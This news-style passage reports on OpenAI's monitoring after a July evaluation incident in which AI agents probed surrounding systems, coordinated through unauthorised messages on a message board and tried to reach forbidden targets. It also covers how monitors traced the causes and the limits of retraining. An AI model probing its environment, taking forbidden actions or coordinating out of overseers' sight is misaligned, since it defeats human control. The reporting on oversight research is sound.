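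The two sides therefore agree on the principle but disagree about what a company does with the misbehaviour it finds. OpenAI's response to the July attack partly answers the critics. The company used monitors to search its records and found that probing of the surrounding systems and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the model. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. The agents had been attempting tasks that were often impossible, and they had no accepted way to give up.

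OpenAI could not easily have diagnosed these causes without monitors. It has since begun rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

It is harder to tell whether the new training removes the underlying tendency. In tests based on the hardest tasks from the July evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed those tests around an incident it already understood, and a model could learn to avoid that kind of attack while keeping the tendency that led to it. Pachocki wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, The Stack reported.

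OpenAI says it wants future models to be so well aligned that they never trigger these safeguards. It would then need to keep staging misbehaviour to test whether the monitors still worked and whether people still responded properly to their alerts.
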